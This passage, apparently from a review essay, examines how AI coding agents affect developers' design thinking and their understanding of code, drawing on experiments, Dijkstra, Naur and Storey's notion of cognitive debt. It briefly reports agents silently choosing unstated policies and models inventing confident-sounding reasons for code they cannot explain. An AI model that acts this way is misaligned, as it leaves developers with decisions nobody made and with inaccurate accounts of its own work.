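| Correct solutions, out of 40 | 18 | 32 |
| Solutions that ran, out of 40 | 19 | 35 |
| Average length | 46 lines | 75 lines |
| Maintainability index (higher is better) | 86 | 76 |

The assistant clearly helped students produce working programs. The gap would probably have been smaller in ordinary work, because students without the assistant couldn't search the web either, and many of them had a sound idea but couldn't remember the Python for it.

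The lower maintainability score is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The index tends to be lower for longer code, and the assisted programs were longer partly because more of them were finished. Among the assisted solutions, those from students who left most of the thinking to the model averaged 34 lines and scored 88, while those from students who devised their own solutions and used the model for checking averaged 105 lines and scored 68. The first group's higher score is poor evidence that it designed better software.

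Saghi and colleagues also measured how similar the valid solutions were to each other. On the algorithmic tasks, the average distance between solutions was about 45% smaller with the assistant, which suggests that it led students towards the same few methods. Only two of the questions had enough solutions in both conditions to compare, though both showed the same pattern. On the system design tasks, there was no reliable difference, but short exercises leave little room for the design choices that shape a real system.

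The students' behaviour during the tasks is harder to reconcile with the discipline claim. With the assistant, they spent significantly less time coming up with ideas, did so less often and had fewer insights. They finished about 20% sooner overall, but they didn't use the time saved to consider more approaches. One student said the model created "a pressure to just give up and ask for an answer". Another had a creative idea but decided it was too much effort to pursue.

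The averages don't show how much the students differed. Eight mainly chose an approach themselves and had the model implement it, and they had 49 insights in total, about six each. Four wrote their own solutions and used the model to test or correct them. Three had the model produce both the idea and the code, then checked the result, and they had four insights in total. The remaining five relied on the model at every stage and had seven insights in total.

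The eight students who came up with the ideas themselves are probably the best evidence that delegation can support abstract thinking. One of them used the model to "get the mundane stuff out of the way" so that typing wouldn't interrupt his thoughts. But the students chose how to work, so these eight may have started with better ideas, as in the experiment on learning a library. An insight is also only a feeling of sudden understanding, and people can have many while producing a bad design.

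The experiment also did not test whether the students could design better or worse afterwards. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) included a later test without AI, but on logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their skill was more closely related to how much independent reasoning they had kept doing than to how often they had asked for help. This fits the differences among the programming students, though people who are bad at logic puzzles probably ask for more help and reason less on their own.

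### Design thinking that happens in the code

Developers do some of their design thinking while they code, so they can lose some of it by handing over the coding. The students in Saghi and colleagues' experiment had many of their insights after they started coding. They had significantly more insights without the assistant than with it, both while generating ideas and while implementing and checking their solutions. Several came from noticing a case in which an apparently good solution would fail. This supports Lars Faye's argument that the problems with a plan often appear only once the software starts to take shape.

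Practitioners who plan carefully report something similar. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted, then refined their specifications as they saw from the implementation what was missing. One participant in the discussion that van Heesch and colleagues recorded writes "one or two feature slices" by hand before bringing in the agent, to show it what the code should look like. Writing them by hand also gives the developer a chance to test the intended design.

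Agents might replace some of this lost feedback with a different kind. Suppose Ana isn't sure whether refunds belong with orders or with payments. An agent could build both versions in an afternoon for her to compare before choosing. Writing both herself would have taken far too long. She might learn more about architecture from ten such comparisons than from a month of routine coding. But she would have to read both versions closely enough to see how they differ, and some consequences would appear only when the shop's needs changed.

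No trial appears to have tested whether directing agents for months makes people better at design or at writing specifications. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning developers to work with or without agents, then having both groups design an unfamiliar system without AI. They could then introduce a new requirement, such as letting customers split a payment between two cards, and ask judges who didn't know which group each design came from how much of it would have to change.

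Researchers could measure specification skill by giving every participant's specification to the same agent and running hidden tests on the software it builds. The task would need some rules that the agent couldn't guess, such as a requirement that a manager approve any refund above £500. Otherwise a capable agent might fill the gaps in a poor specification, and the tests would overstate the participant's planning skill.

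## How much of the underlying code developers must still understand

Developers may lose some design thinking when an agent writes their code, but how well they need to understand that code is a separate question. Most programmers know little about the machine code their computers run, and this rarely causes them problems. Some people expect that programmers will likewise be able to work without understanding much of their ordinary code.

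### The argument from compilers

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into machine code, the numbered instructions that a processor carries out. The argument runs like this:

1. Compilers let programmers stop thinking about machine code.
2. This freed them for more abstract work.
3. Language models do for ordinary code what compilers did for machine code.
4. So developers can stop thinking about ordinary code, and their work will become more abstract again.

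Compilers freed most programmers from working in machine code. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* describes how the first programmers connected physical circuits for each calculation. Later programmers flipped switches to enter binary code, then used assembly language to move data around in memory, and eventually wrote in languages such as Fortran, C and Java. A few specialists still read machine code, for instance to look for security holes, but someone who builds online shops may never see any.

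This plausibly also freed people for more abstract work. A programmer who no longer has to track where the price is stored in memory can think more about how to calculate it. But the new languages also gave programmers precise concepts to think with, such as functions and types, whereas a developer mostly instructs an agent in ordinary English. The evidence that agents have led developers to do more design is still weak. Osmani feels that the level of abstraction has changed again, but thinks that the core of software engineering has not.

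The claim that language models resemble compilers is the most doubtful step in the argument. Rizvi-Martel (2026) defends it in *Agentic Coding*, and speculates that developers will one day "code" requirements in natural language. He compares today's mistrust of agents to the resistance earlier layers of abstraction met. That resistance faded because the layers proved reliable, so the comparison supports his case only if agents also prove reliable. In *English is the new programming language*, the blogger deadneurons describes English as acquiring a "probabilistic compiler" and expects people to rarely need to read code.

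### What a compiler guarantees

A programming language defines what each valid program does, and a compiler has to produce machine code that does the same. Two compilers may translate a program differently, but both versions should give the same results except where the language deliberately leaves something open. If the program breaks the language's rules, the compiler usually rejects it. Compilers have bugs, but so few that a developer whose program doesn't work as expected should nearly always suspect her own code first. As deadneurons says of the language C, she can find the fault at the level at which she wrote the program.

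Marmelab's *AI Coding Assistants Are the New Compilers* (2025) accepts the comparison but points out that the same prompt can give two different programs. The main difference, though, is that English has no definition that settles which programs count as correct translations of a prompt. The variation is a practical nuisance, but few programmers would mind a compiler that chose at random among several correct translations, and a model that gave the same program every time could still give the wrong one.

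Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Give customers 10% off orders over £50." She has left at least three questions open:

| Question | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| What does a customer pay for £60 of goods? | £54, with 10% off everything | £59, with 10% off the part above £50 |
| Do £48 of goods and £4 of delivery qualify? | Yes, the order comes to £52 | No, only goods count |
| A customer pays £54 for £60 of goods, then returns an item priced at £20. What is the refund? | £18, the item's price less 10% | £14, because the £40 of goods she keeps no longer qualifies |

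Combining these answers gives eight different programs, and each of them follows the instruction. The code has to choose:

```
if goods > 50:
    total = goods * 0.9 + delivery
```

Anyone who can read these two lines can see that they take 10% off all the goods and leave delivery out of the calculation. If Ana only tries a £60 order and sees £54, she will be satisfied, and she may not discover the rule for returns until a customer complains. To find out what the shop does, she can read the code, test the case or ask the agent to explain, but rereading her original instruction won't help.

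A manager who gives this instruction to a human programmer leaves the same questions open. But a programmer who writes the refund code by hand will probably notice the question about returns and have to ask or decide, so somebody then knows the answer. An agent may also ask, but if it picks an answer without telling anyone, the shop has a refund policy that nobody chose.

### Dijkstra's objection, and the reply from tests

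The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra raised this problem before language models existed. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he argued that formal symbols are a privilege because a few simple rules for using them exclude many kinds of nonsense, whereas in ordinary language it is easy to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also doubted that switching to ordinary language would save people any work, since changing how people and machines communicate can create more work for both.

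Dijkstra suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use. Developers now build working software with them every day, so he was too pessimistic about what they could do. But his point about precision doesn't depend on how capable the machine is, because even a brilliant programmer couldn't deduce Ana's refund policy from her sentence. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One of these reports the extra work Dijkstra expected, saying that models fill ambiguities with assumptions, which leads to more review, more revisions and more "disconnection from what is being created."

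Defenders of the comparison can reply that tests supply the missing precision. If one test requires a total of £54 for £60 of goods and another requires a refund of £14, Ana needn't care how the program passes them. Another practitioner in the review says developers don't need to trust a model's output when they can check it against a specification. Better models also help, because Ana may get a question about returns before she gets any code, or get code that follows the policy most shops use.

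This reply is strong for small programs and for software whose correct behaviour is easy to state. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and if an agent misreads the task, the tests it writes can repeat the mistake. A developer who added enough tests and definitions to settle every case would be close to writing in a formal language again. Dijkstra predicted something like this. The blogger Alperen Keles thinks a truly compiler-like step would require new formal languages to express informal specifications, and writes that code is still the source of truth for now.

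Current agents are also far less reliable than compilers. Even the best agent tested on *GameASG-Bench* missed at least one requirement on nearly half of the tasks, and developers would keep checking the output of a compiler that failed that often. As agents improve, developers will have less reason to read routine code, but they will still need a way to find out which of the eight programs they have.

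### Naur's view of a program as a theory

Even code that does exactly what its developers wanted eventually has to change. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program handles its problem, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with, justify how it is written, and respond sensibly to requests for changes.

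Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group was highly motivated and received the annotated code, full documentation, much written discussion of the design and personal advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity and power, although the existing structure offered a better way that the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

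According to Naur, documents are not enough because changing a program well means seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought no set of rules could fully capture such resemblances, any more than rules can capture the likeness between two faces. If the online shop starts selling gift cards, a developer who understands its payments may see that a gift card can be treated as another payment method. A developer without that understanding might instead add a special case to the basket, the checkout and the refund page, and both versions could pass the same tests.

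Naur had only a few cases, from his own experience or that of people he knew, so they don't show how often documents fail. His claim that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documents alone goes well beyond this evidence. In the *Echoes of AI* experiment, developers extended strangers' code without the original authors' help, though the task was limited. It is easier to accept Naur's view in a more modest form, that documents leave out some of what their authors know and a reader may not be able to tell what is missing.

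A team that delegates to agents can end up with more documentation than before but understand its code less. Ana's project has a guide to payments, a dependency rule and forty tests, but she can't explain how refunds work. Ghimire and Damian found that context files usually name the right folders but are less reliable about design rules, so a newcomer would still need someone who knows which rules the code follows. Naur considered a program dead once the team that had its theory was dissolved, even if the program still produced useful results. By that standard, a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied would already be dead when it was released.

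*Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) describes an extreme case, a junior engineer who called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code". He passed his manager's instructions on to the agent, and neither he nor his manager necessarily built a theory of the program.

### Staff turnover and explanations on demand

Teams have always lost understanding of their code when people left, and they have also relied on libraries they never fully grasped and on answers copied from websites. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, accepts this and adds that no single person ever had to understand a whole system. But she thinks AI has changed how fast the gap in understanding can grow and how hard it is to notice.

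When Ben leaves, the shop loses his understanding of repeated refund requests, but he could have spent his last month working beside his replacement, which is how Naur thought programmers should pass on a theory. If an agent wrote the refund code and nobody examined it, the replacement has nobody to work beside. For many companies this is only a difference of degree, because they already inherited plenty of code from people who left without explaining it.

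The more serious objection is that a model can explain code whenever someone asks. An agent can read a large project in minutes, answer questions about it and change it, which is much of what Naur expected from a person who has the theory. He believed that the theory was inseparable from human beings, but his argument was about rules and documents, and a trained model isn't obviously either. Whether agents can see the resemblances that the compiler's original developers saw can be tested, and the results so far are mixed. In SlopCodeBench, an agent wrote near-identical code for each command-line option, which looks a lot like the second group's patches. But when Every had agents rewrite a failing system, the best one did about as well as two senior engineers.

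On-demand explanations are most limited when a developer asks why the code behaves as it does. A model can infer from the code that a customer who returns part of an order loses the discount, but it can't determine whether Ana chose this policy or an earlier agent guessed it, unless somebody kept a record. A practitioner cited by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that a model may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which is worse than admitting ignorance. On-demand explanations also depend on Ana realising that there is something to ask about.

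Some people go further and tell Storey that developers often don't need this understanding at all, much as managers have always had to trust their staff. Trusting staff works if someone among them understands the system, but a team that leaves this understanding entirely to an agent is relying on a tool that starts each session with no memory of its earlier reasoning.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

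Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that save time now and make later changes more expensive. Storey places two other kinds of debt beside it:

| Debt | Where it lies | What it limits | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | How the system can change | Three pages each have a copy of the discount calculation |
| Cognitive | In people | How the team can reason about a change | Nobody can predict what a partial return will do to the discount |
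| Intent | In documents and other records | Whether the system still does what people meant it to | Nobody wrote down whether a customer should lose the discount |

The distinction is useful because a team can reduce one debt without reducing the others. An agent can merge the three copies of the calculation without anyone learning how it works. Ana can write down the refund policy, but her colleagues may never read it. Storey suspects that AI will reduce technical debt while the other two grow, and that each kind tends to make the others worse. She uses her model to sort problems and doesn't measure the size of any debt.

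Storey illustrates it with a student team from her entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She concluded that cognitive and intent debt had paralysed them. She acknowledges that the code might have been messy too, so the case can't show how much each debt contributed.

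Writers use the related term comprehension debt in different ways. Storey uses cognitive debt only for a team's shared understanding, and mentions comprehension debt as the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and what they understand. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) applies the term to student teams, using 621 diary entries by 207 students. According to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), Ahmad defines it as the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain it. The diaries described students accepting code they couldn't explain, but also using AI to understand code better, so how much someone uses AI is a poor measure of comprehension debt.

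How much of the code a team needs to understand depends on what it will have to do with it. If the team will throw a prototype away next week, it may lose almost nothing by leaving the code unread. For longer-lived software, some teams postpone understanding on purpose. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), practitioners describe accepting code because it works, then giving any bugs back to the AI and rerunning the tests. The study calls this bypassing, rather than repaying, the debt that builds up when developers don't understand their code. These teams may never need to learn the code if the agent can always fix the next bug, but if one day it can't, the developers will have to learn the system during an emergency.

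### What researchers have measured

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared how well people understand code they wrote themselves and code they produced with a model. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each completed two short Java tasks, one with a chat assistant and one without, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The researchers didn't mention that a test of understanding would follow. They then planted four errors in each participant's two programs and five in a program the participant had never seen, written for the third task.

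| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the model | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code they had produced with the model less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code written by a stranger. The difference between model-assisted and self-written code was only just statistically significant in the main analysis, which combined speed with errors found (p = 0.043). The loss of understanding was also small compared with the time saved. With the model, participants finished programming about ten minutes sooner, then spent half a minute longer looking for errors and missed about one extra error for every three people. In professional work, though, a single missed error could outweigh the ten minutes saved.

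Part of the difference was due to memory. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the model-assisted code. Memory for exact lines fades, so the advantage of having written the code could shrink within weeks, though developers who remember why they wrote it that way may keep more of that advantage. The model was also fairly weak, so participants often had to correct its work. With a stronger agent, they might engage less with the code and understand it less well.

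Both programs had passed the researchers' tests before participants began searching for errors, which supports Storey's claim that working code can hide a lack of understanding. One participant described checking the generated code as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." However, participants had some awareness of the problem. Although about half rated their understanding of both programs equally, those who gave higher ratings tended to find errors faster.

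The gap that Balepur and colleagues found among students who used an agent was large. How well a student's first program worked was almost unrelated to how well she understood it. Agent users whose code contained a smaller proportion of comments understood it better. The comment result is exploratory and comes from 27 people, and agents may write more comments when the code is complicated, but it does not support the idea that developers understand code better when it contains more explanation.

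The best counter-evidence comes from *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026). Ten experienced developers used an agent to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines, then explained their work. One passed 112 of 136 tests but scored zero for understanding, saying "I didn't really look at any files." But four others averaged 104.5 tests passed and 10.8 out of 14 for understanding, although they had source code open for only 1.5% of the session. They spent about a quarter of the time watching the agent work, and checked the running application more than the other participants did.

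So developers may be able to understand a change fairly well without reading much code in the usual sense. The scores are generous, though, because up to 6 of the 14 points were for describing the process of working with the agent. Developers who watch the agent also see some of its edits. The study had only ten participants, and the researchers grouped them by their results, so it can't show that watching caused the understanding. Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding between working with and without AI, except that those who let the AI steer them struggled.

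All these tests took place within hours of the work, on small programs or a few new features. No study appears to have measured how well a team understands its own system after agents have written most of it for a year. Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean a shared, long-term loss of understanding, so her main claim remains untested.

### Practices meant to restore understanding

Tavantzis and colleagues sort the many remedies practitioners have proposed into those that prevent the debt and those that reduce it later. To prevent it, some teams use "comprehension gates", which stop developers from merging code they can't explain. In one version, the agent quizzes the developer and blocks the commit until she answers. Other teams never generate more code than they can review in one sitting. To reduce existing debt, teams hold walkthroughs, rotate who looks after each part of the system, or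 set aside time to rework generated code.

The review reports opinions and experiences and doesn't test whether the advice works. Many of the sources were also responding to a blog post by Storey, one of the review's authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Some of the advice is still sensible. One source says people should keep especially close control of logins, payments, data deletion and database changes, where a misunderstanding can do lasting damage. Another accepts shallower understanding of short-lived prototypes. On that advice, Ana can ignore the code for a Christmas banner but should be able to explain how refunds work.

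Storey suggests having developers explain code they didn't write. Because generating code now takes little effort, she also suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with a different design, so that the team can learn from the comparison. She warns against letting AI write all the explanations, since a team may then seem to understand the code when it doesn't. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes her prototype tool, which reflects this concern. A developer builds a guided route through a feature's goals, decisions, code, tests and open questions. The AI looks for outdated or missing stops and asks questions, but by default a person writes the answers.

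Storey's own experience shows how much discipline this takes. In one evening of AI-assisted work on the tool, she made more than 20 commits and recorded none of the reasons. The next day, the tool's AI pointed out that a new design decision contradicted a written record still marked as accepted. She put off answering its questions for some days and found the writing tedious, though it helped her when she returned to the project weeks later. Storey says nobody has yet validated the tool's effect on understanding. She plans to compare tours written by people with tours written by AI, and to assess how writing a tour improves the author's understanding as well as the readers'.

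*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one such tool in a small trial with 16 participants, some of whom saw a live diagram of the project their agent was building. Those who saw the diagram had similar overall scores for understanding the project to those who didn't, but they understood more about how its parts were related. They also reported higher mental demand and less trust in the agent, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they kept thinking.
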